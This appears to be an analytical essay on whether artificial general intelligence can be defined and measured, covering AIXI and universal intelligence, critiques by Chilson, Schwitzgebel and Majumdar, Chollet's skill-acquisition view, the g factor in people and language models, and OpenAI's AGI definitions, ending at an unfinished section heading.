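AIXI has the highest possible score when the same machine sets both its expectations and the weights in the test. With a different machine for the test, its score can be arbitrarily close to zero while another agent scores nearly 1. Any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, scores almost as high as possible with some choice of machine for the test. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because it depends on the choice of machine.

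These results rely on very lopsided weights, which can make any average misleading. Someone could make Norway's average temperature higher than Egypt's by giving nearly all the weight to a thermometer in a Norwegian sauna, but that wouldn't make it arbitrary to call Egypt hotter. With temperature, however, there is an obvious reason to weight each region by its area, and nobody has found a comparably natural reference machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller to find one by letting machines simulate each other at random, with shorter translators more likely, and seeing which machines came up most often in the long run. The attempt failed because the frequencies never converge.

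They also considered allowing only machines that a short translator connects to some standard machine. But somebody would have to choose the standard machine, and the rule might not exclude the bad machines, since the translator for a machine that favours a simple routine, such as doing nothing, needn't be very long.

Even if one reference machine were the natural choice, we would still need a reason to weight environments by simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the effort to tie intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter use it because an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations, so a test should on average reward agents that do. This is a reasonable way to test learning from scratch, but an environment's simplicity has little to do with its importance. If describing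 a hospital takes a million bits, the formula gives it a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A game in which the agent only has to alternate between two buttons gets a vastly larger weight, even though most people who want to know whether a machine is generally intelligent care more about the hospital.

### Nobody is better at everything

An agent that dominates another scores at least as high with any weights, so we could compare systems A and B in the four-task example without choosing weights. We can't do this over all computable environments, because Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent dominates any other there.

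The proof starts from the fact that two different agents must at some point act differently after the same experiences. Suppose one opens a left-hand door and the other opens the right-hand one. One computable environment leads them to those doors, then gives the maximum reward forever to whichever agent opens the left one and nothing to the agent that opens the right. Another computable environment does the opposite. Each agent therefore outperforms the other in some environment, even if one is AIXI and the other always opens the left-hand door.

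This affects the definition of superintelligence as being smarter than humans in every way. If "every way" includes every computable environment, the definition is contradictory, because some environments reward only what a human would do. Good and Bostrom avoid this by referring to intellectual activities and domains of interest, which wouldn't normally include opening an arbitrary door for a prize. People who define superintelligence as outperforming humans at every task therefore have to restrict the list of tasks, and they can't settle disagreements about the list by including everything.

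The proof also shows why beating another agent in one environment may be weak evidence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter imagine someone who puts twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Anyone who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note an intelligent person will have learned to say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent person who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Yes was still the intelligent answer, given what the first person knew. That is why Legg and Hutter average over many environments, although averaging brings back the problem of how to weight them.

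Another way to judge agents is by how well they do in the end. Leike and Hutter mention an agent that explores more than AIXI does. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible from wherever it is, whatever the reference machine. But it has to try things it knows are very likely to be disastrous. An agent could also meet this standard by falling into a pit where nothing it does makes any difference, because every action there is the best possible.

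### An ideal that nobody can compute

AIXI can't run on any computer. To find the shortest program that describes an environment, a computer would have to tell which programs eventually produce an answer and which run forever, and Turing proved that no general method can do this. Legg and Hutter add that even if a computer could find the shortest programs, working out the consequences of every possible action would take far too long.

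The score has the same problem. Legg and Veness describe it as "only asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can approach the answer over time but never finish. To estimate it, Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, testing an agent in each, and giving more weight to environments with shorter programs. The tester would have to reset the agent's memory between environments if the same ones came up in a predictable order.

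Legg and Hutter compare intelligence with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern that any program could exploit. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so people use a set of statistical tests. But someone could construct a sequence that follows a rule and still passes all the tests, so passing them is not a good definition of randomness. They conclude that a clear definition with imperfect tests is better than treating the tests as the definition. This seems right, and it means that the concept of general intelligence isn't incoherent just because AIXI can't be computed.

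An agent could score nearly as high as AIXI without working anything like it. Leike and Hutter point out that it could do this by storing AIXI's response to everything that could happen in a fixed number of initial steps, and then doing anything at all. A giant table, like Block's conversation machine, would therefore count as highly intelligent. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they don't care whether an agent "looks intelligent on the inside".

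### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept a goal-based definition much like Pinker's but, unlike him, conclude that general intelligence exists and comes in degrees. But they deny that anyone can put those degrees on a single scale without making arbitrary choices.

Besides the difficulty of choosing weights, there is no definitive way to divide up goals and environments. Counting how many a system can handle requires deciding, for example, whether driving in snow and driving in rain are different environments. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid arbitrary choices by basing their weights on computation rather than on human concerns, but the choice of reference machine is also arbitrary.

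Chilson and Schwitzgebel also point out that few environments suit people. We can't carry out many of our plans in the deep sea, inside the Earth's crust or at the centre of a star. We can't detect electric fields in water, or work out a hundred digits of pi in our heads. They think calling a language model stupid because it fails in a desert without power would be as unfair as a dolphin blaming us for our poor echolocation. This is a good reason not to treat human tasks as the only ones that count.

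If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, the common graph of intelligence over time, in which a curve passes a mouse, a village idiot and Einstein before shooting upwards, makes little sense. They point out that intelligence can't grow exponentially unless there is some scale on which to measure it. Pinker made a similar complaint about comparing growth in AI's intelligence with the spread of a pandemic. We can count infected people, but nobody has said what we would count to measure AI's intelligence.

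They also conclude that if intelligence has many dimensions, a mistake no human would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, reveals a gap in one dimension but is little evidence about the others. Similarly, people see optical illusions, but we don't take that as proof that they lack general intelligence. This conclusion helps defenders of AGI, because if intelligence were a single quantity, one such mistake could show that a system was far below the human level.

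### Majumdar's theorems

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) tries to prove a stronger conclusion mathematically. He defines AGI by nine requirements, including competence across most tasks, learning new ones quickly, benefiting from earlier experience, and staying within constraints. Whether a system meets them depends on the set of tasks, how likely or important each one is, how people measure success, and what resources the system may use. He concludes that claims about AGI are "undefined" unless they specify all four.

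That advice is sensible, and most of it follows directly from his definition. A claim that most people in the room speak French is also incomplete until we know which room. The theorems are meant to show more, but several depend on assumptions that weaken them.

The first shows that a system may count as AGI with one set of tasks and not with another. To prove it, Majumdar gives all the weight to a single task that the system does well, then to one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two results. But with all the weight on chess, a program that only plays chess would meet his requirement of breadth, which is an objection to testing breadth with one task. Choosing the pass mark also can't ensure that the system meets every requirement, since two of them concern how much it improves with experience or with tools.

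His second result is that AGI is fragile: he writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the mix of tasks can destroy it. But his proof assumes a change larger than the failure rate that the definition tolerates. Suppose a system counts as AGI if it fails on no more than 5 per cent of tasks, and it currently fails on 1 per cent. Moving half a per cent of the weight to tasks it can't do raises its failure rate to at most 1.5 per cent, so it still counts as AGI. About 4 per cent of the weight has to move before it reaches the limit. Arbitrarily small changes matter only for a system already at the limit, and the same is true of any test with a pass mark.

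Another theorem is that if someone may choose any weights for a finite list of tasks, the lowest weighted average they can give a system is its score on its worst task. This is correct, because they can put all the weight on that task. Majumdar infers that no system could count as AGI under every choice of weights. The theorem implies almost the opposite, because a system that scores at least 0.8 on every task will pass a threshold of 0.7 with any weights.

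His proof that no system can be robust against every kind of disturbance contains a plain mistake. He assumes that a disturbance makes the system noticeably worse on some share of tasks, however small, and concludes that the system fails the requirement. But the requirement allows a certain share of such tasks, so the last step works only if the allowed share is zero.

Majumdar's result about experience is standard, but he misreads it. It limits the average gap between how well a system does on the tasks it learned from and on new ones, not how much the system can learn. The less a system's final state depends on the particular tasks it saw, the smaller that gap must be. Its performance on those tasks therefore becomes a better guide to its performance on new ones, whereas Majumdar says it becomes a less reliable one.

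Finally, Majumdar argues that no program, including an AI examining itself, can always tell whether a system is an AGI. He relies on Rice's theorem, which shows that no method can correctly decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about what the program does. But the theorem covers programs that may run forever, and Majumdar's agents have limited time and memory. If each task must also end by a deadline and there are finitely many tasks, a checker could in principle run the agent on all of them and count the failures. He might be able to prove a similar result for infinitely many tasks, but only with a further argument.

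Even if he succeeded, that would not make the concept incoherent. No method can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, but what it means for a program to stop is still clear.

### Choosing environments that matter

If the trouble comes from including every environment, an obvious remedy is to include only those that somebody has a reason to care about. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the practical case for this by pointing out that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI was learning to drive. AIXI starts with no particular knowledge of Earth. A driving program would do worse than AIXI in most other computable environments, but that is no reason to prefer AIXI for driving.

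Restricting the list to simple environments isn't enough. The one that rewards an agent for opening the left-hand door is very simple, so Leike and Hutter's dominance result still holds for many smaller sets. We have to choose environments by content, for example by listing the work people are paid for or the problems scientists want to solve. One system can be better at everything on a list like that.

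Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to restrict generality to important tasks, including some that humans can't do. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as infeasible because no finite system could have strong ability in every computable environment. But this objection works only against a definition that requires a perfect score. Legg and Hutter proposed a scale, which can be useful even if no system reaches the top.

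The drawback of choosing a list is that people will choose different ones. An employer, a biologist and an army general would each leave out things the others consider essential. They could then agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent. As long as each of them says which list they are using, this is no worse than two people disagreeing about whether a city is "close" when only one of them has a car.

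### Rankings that survive a change of weights

The four-task example showed that people who disagree about weights can still agree on a ranking. Different reference machines can likewise give some of the same rankings. Suppose a third agent, R, gets a reward of 0.85 in the card game and 0.75 in the maze. R doesn't dominate P, which does slightly better in the card game, or Q, which does slightly better in the maze. On the first reference machine R scores about 0.236, ahead of P's 0.228. On the second it scores 0.214, ahead of Q's 0.206. R therefore comes first on both machines, even though P and Q change places.

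We can work out how far this goes. If w is the card game's share of the total weight, R beats P when

$$0.85w+0.75(1-w)>0.9w+0.1(1-w)$$

This holds as long as w is less than about 93 per cent. A similar calculation shows that R beats Q as long as w is more than about 7 per cent. So anyone who gives each game at least a tenth of the weight will put R first. By contrast, P beats Q only if the card game has more than half the weight, so people who disagree even slightly about which game matters more will rank P and Q differently.

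Instead of giving each agent one number, a researcher could report which comparisons hold across a stated range of weights. Some pairs would have no ranking, such as P and Q if the range included weights above and below one half. Somebody would have to choose the range and exclude the extreme weights in Leike and Hutter's examples. But it is much easier to agree that no single game should count for 95 per cent than to agree on exactly how much each game should count.

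This seems to be the best answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument, and they could accept it. They deny that there is a correct scale, and this method doesn't need one. It also fits how people compare each other. Most people would say that a competent adult has a wider range of abilities than a toddler, though few could say by how much.

### Measuring how a system learns

All the measures so far assess how well a system performs. In 2019 Chollet instead defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", in a passage that Goldfeder and colleagues quote. His measure takes into account what was built into the system, how much practice it has had, and how different the new tasks are from the ones it practised on.

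Suppose two people get the same mark in a Dutch exam after a year of study. One already spoke German and had lessons every day, while the other spoke only Japanese and had one lesson a week. On Chollet's definition, the second person has shown more intelligence, because she achieved as much with less help. The table of perfect chess endings never learns anything and its programmers put in all its skill, so it would do badly by this definition, as would Deep Blue.

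Universal intelligence partly covers this, because an agent that learns quickly collects more reward. But Legg and Hutter thought it wrong to build limits on computing resources into the definition. They wrote that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is compatible with Chollet's use of practice and built-in knowledge, which are things a system has already received, not limits on its computing resources.

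Goldfeder and colleagues call Chollet's definition inconsistent, but they again object mainly to the word "general". Like him, they want to measure how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, which they think is a clearer standard than testing everything it can already do.

Measuring efficiency requires deciding how much knowledge a system started with, which is hard for a language model that has read much of the internet. Chollet tried to reduce this problem by designing his ARC-AGI puzzles to require little prior knowledge. People also care about acquired skill. A patient would rather have a good surgeon who learned slowly than a brilliant beginner. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think that acquired skill and the ability to adapt are different kinds of capacity, with no natural way to weigh one against the other.

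Chollet's definition also depends on the choice of tasks, because it refers to "a scope of tasks". If one system learned languages quickly and mazes slowly, and another did the reverse, we would again need weights to compare them. The choice of weights matters less in practice if such cases are rare. If systems that learn some things quickly usually learn other things quickly too, most reasonable weights will rank them in nearly the same order.

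## Do mental abilities go together? The g factor in people and in language models

Whether systems that are good at one task tend to be good at others is an empirical question. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, and researchers have studied it in language models since 2023.

### Spearman's schoolboys

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman published *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. At a preparatory school he obtained boys' exam results in classics, French, English and mathematics, and a ranking of their musical ability. He also measured how small a difference in pitch each boy could hear. He then calculated the correlation between each pair of measures. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and a negative number means boys who do well at one thing tend to do badly at the other.

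All 15 correlations were positive, from 0.83 for classics and French down to 0.40 for musical ability and hearing small differences in pitch. Musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch. At a village school, Spearman also asked the oldest child to rank the others for "sharpness and common sense out of school", and found that common sense was closely related to the other abilities. He concluded that all these abilities depend, to different degrees, on some common function or group of functions.

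Spearman was too confident about the details. His main results came from only 22 boys. Measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, so he corrected for it. When he compared what the school subjects had in common with what music and pitch had in common, one method of correction gave a correlation of 1.04, which is impossible, and another gave 0.96. He averaged the two and concluded that the true correlation was exactly 1.

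But other psychologists have confirmed the basic finding many times. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different mental tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50. They add that researchers have found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs, deer and orangutans.

### How to extract a factor

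Suppose a large group of people takes three tests, and each pair of tests correlates at 0.5. A statistician who wants to combine the three scores into one first rescales them so that each test has a variance of 1. (Variance is a measure of how spread out the scores are.) The total variance is then 3. Next she looks for the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, because otherwise she could increase the variance just by using bigger weights. The three tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each, and the variance of the sum is

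$$\tfrac13\,(1+1+1+6\times 0.5)=2$$

where the 6 counts each of the three pairs twice. This weighted sum, the first principal component, carries two of the three units of variance, or two thirds. For k tests that all correlate at r, where r isn't negative, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

Even if the three tests were unrelated, the first component would account for a third of the variance. So Pinker was right to tell Aaronson that a statistician can always extract a component from a set of correlated scores. We learn something only from the component's size and from whether every test contributes to it positively.

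A related method, factor analysis, is designed to separate what the tests share from what is specific to each. In the same example, each test correlates at about 0.71 with the shared factor. Squaring that gives 0.5, so the factor accounts for half the variance. The same scores can give 67 per cent or 50 per cent depending on the method, so percentages from different studies are only roughly comparable.

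When tests correlate, their weighting matters less. Suppose one examiner weights the three tests equally, while another gives the first test 80 per cent of the weight and the others 10 per cent each. Their overall scores will correlate at about 0.90. If the tests were uncorrelated, the scores would correlate at 0.71. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports that the general factors psychologists extract from independently built sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95. So psychologists can disagree about which tests to use and still rank people in almost the same order.

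### "Intelligence is what the tests test"

In *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* (1923), the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test". This is closer to an operational definition than a circular one, though people often quote it as an example of circularity. Anyone can mark a ready-made test without knowing what intelligence is, much as a nurse can read a thermometer without a theory of fever.

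The circularity returns if we define intelligence tests as the tests that measure intelligence. Boring could instead count a new test as an intelligence test if people's scores on it correlate with their scores on the existing ones. This avoids the circularity, but what counts as intelligence then depends on the first tests. If psychologists had started with sprinting and the long jump, the same procedure would have led them to a factor for athletic ability.

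Boring meant his sentence only as a starting point, to be extended by further observation. He compared intelligence to power in physics, which is the amount of work done in a given time, and compared special abilities to the machines that use the power. Pinker's comparison of g with horsepower is very similar. Boring also warned against treating the score as a measure of the whole mind. Some competent surgeons in the American army did badly on its tests, and he thought this meant only that they had taken longer to learn their profession.

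A maze measures an animal's skill at mazes, and Boring thought nobody should call it an intelligence test until observation showed that animals that do well in mazes also do well at other things. Similarly, we can't assume that a question that is a good sign of general ability in a person is also one in a program.

### Correlations without a general factor

The correlations don't prove that a single common function is at work, though Spearman thought they did. Suppose each child's marks in three tests are decided by dice. In the first version, a red die counts towards all three tests, and the child throws a separate white die for each test. In the second version, the child throws only three dice. Test A adds the first and second, test B the second and third, and test C the third and first.

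In both versions, any two tests share one of their two dice, so over many children their scores correlate at 0.5, and the first component accounts for two thirds of the variance. Only the first version has a general factor, the red die, because no die in the second counts towards all three tests. Nobody could use the correlations to tell the two versions apart.

Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, did this on a larger scale. He designed ten imaginary tests that depended on 145 dice. Of these, 109 counted towards one test each, and the other 36 counted towards two to five tests each. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to produce marks for 36 imaginary boys. The marks passed Spearman's mathematical check for a general factor. Thomson concluded that Spearman's calculations couldn't show whether general ability existed, but added that this didn't disprove it. *A Gaggle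 of g's*, a later account of the dispute, describes Thomson repeating the argument in one publication after another, while Spearman replied much less.

In Thomson's theory, the dice stand for many small mental processes, and any two tests correlate because they draw on some of the same processes. *Measuring mental capacity* compares a modern version of this theory with Spearman's and finds that the two can't be distinguished statistically, although they imply very different accounts of how the brain works.

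Psychologists have raised other objections to Thomson's theory. Some very narrow tests correlate strongly with g, though they ought to draw on few processes. Repeating a list of digits forwards and repeating one backwards should draw on many of the same processes, yet they correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes destroys one ability, whereas the theory predicts a more general decline.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), relate these objections and propose a third explanation. They ask us to imagine comparing lakes. Lakes with cleaner water might also have more kinds of fish and healthier plants, and a statistician could extract a general factor of lake quality. But biologists wouldn't look for a single substance behind it, because they know that clean water helps plants, plants help fish, and so on. Mental abilities may help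 each other in the same way. A child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies, and better strategies let her use her memory more efficiently. In their model each ability grows according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_i x_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{M_{ij}\,x_j x_i}{K_i}$$

Here x_i is the level of one ability, a_i is how fast it grows, K_i is the level it would reach on its own, and M_ij is how much another ability j helps it. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help it gets:

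$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\neq i}M_{ij}\,x_j$$

Suppose there are only two abilities, memory and strategy, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. A child whose limits are both 3 ends up with 6 in each. A second child, with a limit of 6 for memory and 3 for strategy, ends up with 10 in memory and 8 in strategy. Her better memory has improved her strategies, although her limit for strategy is the same as the first child's. If the two limits vary equally and independently from child to child, the final abilities will correlate at 0.8.

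The g factor may therefore be a useful summary of people's test scores without corresponding to a single thing in their heads. Van der Maas and colleagues consider it well established as a statistic but much more controversial as a cause.

### Constantin's question and Pinker's cars

Sarah Constantin asked Pinker whether g might still make sense beyond the human range, without suggesting that it extends "to godlike infinity". As Aaronson paraphrased her, she pointed out that g accounts for much of the variation in people's test scores and correlates with physical traits such as the thickness of the cortex. Legg had discussed her question at length in his 2008 doctoral thesis.

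Pinker answered that g works like a consumer magazine's overall rating of cars, or the total score in the modern pentathlon. Cars with more powerful engines may also have better suspension and sound systems, and good swimmers may on average be better at fencing and shooting. But these correlations don't explain how engines or bodies work, and imagining a "supervehicle" at the far end of the scale won't help anyone build one.

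The comparison is good, but it also supports Constantin. Expensive cars tend to be better in many ways because a maker who charges more can spend more on every part. Knowing this, we can predict fairly safely that a car costing twice as much as any car today would have both a better engine and a better sound system. The prediction holds as long as the cause of the correlation still operates. Mental abilities also correlate in people, but nobody agrees on the cause. Pinker thinks g probably reflects the general health and efficiency of the brain. If so, it would tell us very little about machines, which don't have brains.

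Pinker also argued that if superintelligence meant very high IQ scores, it had existed since the 1970s. A few lines of code can recall strings of digits far better than anyone, and old AI programs beat people at multiple-choice vocabulary tests, analogies and puzzles about completing a pattern of shapes, but none of these abilities helped anyone drive a car or cure cancer.

These programs show that abilities that go together in people can occur separately in machines. That is a strong reason not to interpret a program's IQ score as we would a person's. The programs are a weaker response to Constantin, because each could answer only the kind of question its programmers had in mind. On a mixed set of tests, a program that recalls digits would get one very high score and many zeros, which nobody would call a high level of general ability on any sensible weighting of the tests.

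Pinker then asked for the IQ of GPT-3, the picture generator DALL-E and the Go program AlphaGo, and said the question made no sense. He was right about those three, because they had hardly any tasks in common. But soon there were hundreds of language models that could all take the same tests.

### Factor analyses of language models

In an early attempt in 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed the results of 29 language models on HELM, a collection of language tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), three factors fitted the results best: comprehension, reasoning, and predicting the next words of a text. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with prediction. Models with more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) tended to do better at comprehension.

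Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample. In March 2024 they downloaded the results of 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-copies, leaving 591. The 12 tests ranged from school maths problems to choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, more than the 40 to 50 per cent usual in people. They found only one other factor, which combined reading with knowledge. They had expected separate factors for reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge.

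Studies from 2026 have mostly found a large first factor too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks (sets of test questions). *AGC-Bench* (2026) looked for a general factor in creativity across 83 models and six areas of creative work. Krakauer had complete results for 19 models on five benchmarks.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
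| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 benchmarks | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explains almost 70 per cent of the variance. But a check against random data suggests that up to three factors are real, so a large first factor doesn't rule out others.

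Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, goes a step further and publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers dozens of benchmarks, and most models have taken only some of them. Epoch therefore assumes that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score is

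$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Suppose two benchmarks have difficulties of 130 and 150, both with a steepness of 0.1. A model with a capability of 140 should score about 73 per cent on the easier one and 27 per cent on the harder one. Epoch can use this to compare models tested on different benchmarks, much as chess ratings are used to compare players who have never played each other.

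The formula assumes a single dimension, so the index can't be evidence that only one exists. If a model scored 27 per cent on the easier benchmark and 73 per cent on the harder one, no value of C would fit both scores. In 2025 Epoch examined what a single dimension leaves out and found a second one, which it jokingly called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because, relative to their general level, they were better at long tasks with software and worse at mathematics and understanding images.

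### Why models' scores rise together

Language models could show a general factor without having a general ability, for several reasons. One is that developers release new models every few months, and newer models do better at almost everything, so scores on different tests correlate when old and new models are compared together. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren of different ages because both increase with age.

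Spearman had the same problem with older and younger boys, and he removed the effect of age with a formula that works equally well for release dates. If two tests correlate with each other at r₁₂, and with the release date at r₁ₜ and r₂ₜ, the correlation that remains among models of the same date is

$$\frac{r_{12}-r_{1t}\,r_{2t}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{1t}^2)(1-r_{2t}^2)}}$$

Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.82 among eight benchmarks. Controlling for the models' release dates would reduce it to about 0.05 if each benchmark correlated with release date at 0.9, or to about 0.65 if each correlated at 0.7. In Krakauer's data, the general score rises steadily with release date, from Llama 2 in 2023 to OpenAI's o1-preview in 2024.

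Time can't be the whole explanation, though. Eight of Krakauer's models came out between March 2023 and March 2024, and the average correlation among them was even higher, at 0.90. Most of the models in Ilić and Gignac's data also came out within a few months of each other.

Those models differed a lot in size, which is another possible explanation. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. They also describe an experiment in which Google researchers trained four versions of the PaLM 2 model, with 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters, and gave them 27 tests. The larger versions did better, though the gains were uneven. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers deliberately varied the size.

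Developers also all train their models on much of the same internet text, and many public models are modified copies or mixtures of a few others. These overlaps alone might make models good or bad at the same things.

The benchmarks may also be too similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own 75 per cent figure partly as a warning that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. If a class took ten vocabulary tests, a general factor would certainly appear. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes a way to check how much each benchmark adds, by splitting the result on every question into a general part and a part specific to that benchmark. But the method has to assume the two parts are unrelated, which may not be true.

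*AGC-Bench* partly answers this worry by testing creativity, which most benchmarks don't measure. After the researchers removed the effect of models' reasoning ability, one factor still explained 76.8 per cent of the variance. But this adjustment doesn't remove all the effects of size, date and money. A company with a large budget can hire people to improve its model's poems and, separately, its proofs.

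If developers improve each ability by separate work, the general factor reflects their spending and will last only while they keep funding work on all of them. If making one model larger improves many abilities together, as in the PaLM 2 experiment, then those abilities have a common cause that engineers can use, even if it isn't a single faculty. Both seem to be happening, and factor analysis of finished models can't show how much each contributes.

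### Uneven abilities

Some abilities of language models are almost uncorrelated. Krakauer found a correlation of 0.04 between a benchmark for writing short programs and a hard test of general knowledge. His second component explained about 7 per cent of the variance and separated school maths and programming from harder maths and science.

Krakauer also argues that models have been growing more specialised since developers began training them to reason at length. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92 per cent of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained only four models, however, and with four models and four benchmarks, even unrelated scores would typically give a first component of about 60 per cent. The drop may be real, but these figures are very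 weak evidence for it, and Krakauer calls his results provisional.

Factor analysis also misses some of the biggest gaps in what models can do. It works on differences between models, so a task that every model fails completely or does perfectly has no effect on the result. If no language model could smell, a test of smell would add nothing to the correlations, and the general factor would look as strong as before.

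### Correlated abilities and broad abilities

Ilić and Gignac mention a proposal to redefine AGI as the existence of positive correlations among AI systems' abilities, rather than as a level of ability. This definition is precise, but it isn't the one most people want. Suppose three programs take four tests, and the first scores 1 per cent on all of them, the second 2 per cent and the third 3 per cent. The correlations are perfect, yet none of the programs can do anything useful. Now suppose three other programs all score between 97 and 99 per cent on every test, with small differences that follow no pattern. There is no general factor, but each program has a wide range of abilities.

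So a general factor is neither necessary nor sufficient for breadth. It does help people compare systems without agreeing on how to weight each test, and predict how a model will do on a test it hasn't taken. The essay *Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ* compares IQ to a "football quotient", an overall score for football skill. The score would be useful for picking a team and might even help a basketball coach, but two players could have the same score and quite different skills.

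A general factor across models shows even less about the inside of any one model, because the correlations behind it exist only across a group of models. If every company built its model from separate programs for law, mathematics and poetry, and richer companies bought better versions of all three, there would be a strong general factor but no general mechanism in any model. If instead every model contained the same excellent mechanism for learning, and the models differed only in the books they were trained on, the general factor might be weak, because the shared mechanism wouldn't vary. To find out which case is closer to the truth, researchers have to look inside a model or interfere with it, for example by disabling parts of it and seeing which abilities suffer.

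### Better and better gadgets

Pinker forecast "just better and better gadgets" instead of AGI. His examples suggested that engineers would build separate systems for driving, translating, emptying the dishwasher and predicting the shapes of proteins.

This forecast has held up poorly for work that people do with text. Krakauer cites researchers who showed in 2023 that GPT-4 could solve new problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. In 2026, researchers can give 156 models the same ten benchmarks because one model now normally attempts them all. Pinker had also said that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show off how well it could imitate them. People now use its successors for all three, as well as for translation and programming.

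The forecast has been more accurate for physical work, where driverless taxis rely on systems that engineers built for driving. The best-known program for predicting protein shapes is also specialized and can't hold a conversation. Even general-purpose models often use separate tools, such as a calculator or a search engine, so a defender of Pinker could describe them as a collection of gadgets with a very good way of choosing among them. But the same model has to understand the request, choose the tool and interpret the result, whether the subject is tax or chemistry, which is itself a broad ability.

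Pinker also asked why anyone would want a general system. One possible reason, based on the PaLM 2 experiment, is that a single expensive training process can improve many abilities. A company that wants a model that translates well may get one that also programs fairly well, for less than it would cost to build a separate model for each task.

He could reply that a language model is still a gadget with many uses. In July 2022 Aaronson had already pointed out that we can think of planes and smartphones as "mere tools" only because people can still do many things that the devices can't. If a machine that did everything important better than people also counted as a gadget, the forecast could never have failed, so it would be no evidence against AGI.

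## How the definitions in use fare, and the claims made for GPT-6 Astra

Pinker said that most definitions of AGI are circular or mystical. We can check this by asking whether each definition that companies and researchers now use explains intelligence with the word "intelligence" or a synonym, and whether it requires something impossible. We can also ask whether two judges with the same evidence would agree on whether a system meets the definition.

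### OpenAI's charter and the profit threshold

Under OpenAI's charter, a system is AGI if it is highly autonomous and does better than humans at most work that has economic value. This definition doesn't mention intelligence, and it doesn't require anything impossible, since a system could fail at some of the work and still qualify. But it doesn't say how to measure "most". In a town with 100 workers, 60 might drive, cook, build and nurse, while the other 40 work at desks and earn 55 per cent of the wages. A machine that outperformed people at all the desk jobs, but at no other jobs, would outperform them at most of the work if we counted wages, but at less than half if we counted workers. The charter also doesn't say whether the machine has to beat the average worker or the best one.

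The work that counts as valuable also changes as machines take it over. If software translates contracts for almost nothing, customers may spend much less on translation, and it would make up a smaller share of the economy. A machine's score measured this way could therefore fall because the machine had succeeded. Goldfeder and colleagues call the charter's definition impossible to assess because testers would face an ever-growing set of tasks. That seems too strong, since judges could agree to use the jobs and wages of a particular year, though the charter doesn't specify one.

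OpenAI has also used a looser wording in *Our vision for the future of AGI*, where the term means AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This is very close to Pinker's example of a circular definition. We can read it as a claim about performance, as we can with Good's and Bostrom's definitions, but it leaves open how many tasks a machine must do better than humans. The company may be losing interest in the term. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, published in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

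The profit threshold of about $100 billion, reportedly in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, is the most precise definition and also the worst. Two accountants would usually agree on whether a company had made that much, though they might disagree on whether its systems "could" make it, which takes a forecast. But Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, point out that narrow technologies such as the iPhone also earn billions. A brilliant system could also fail the test if its makers gave it away or a rival's equally good system forced prices down.

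### Google DeepMind's levels and profiles

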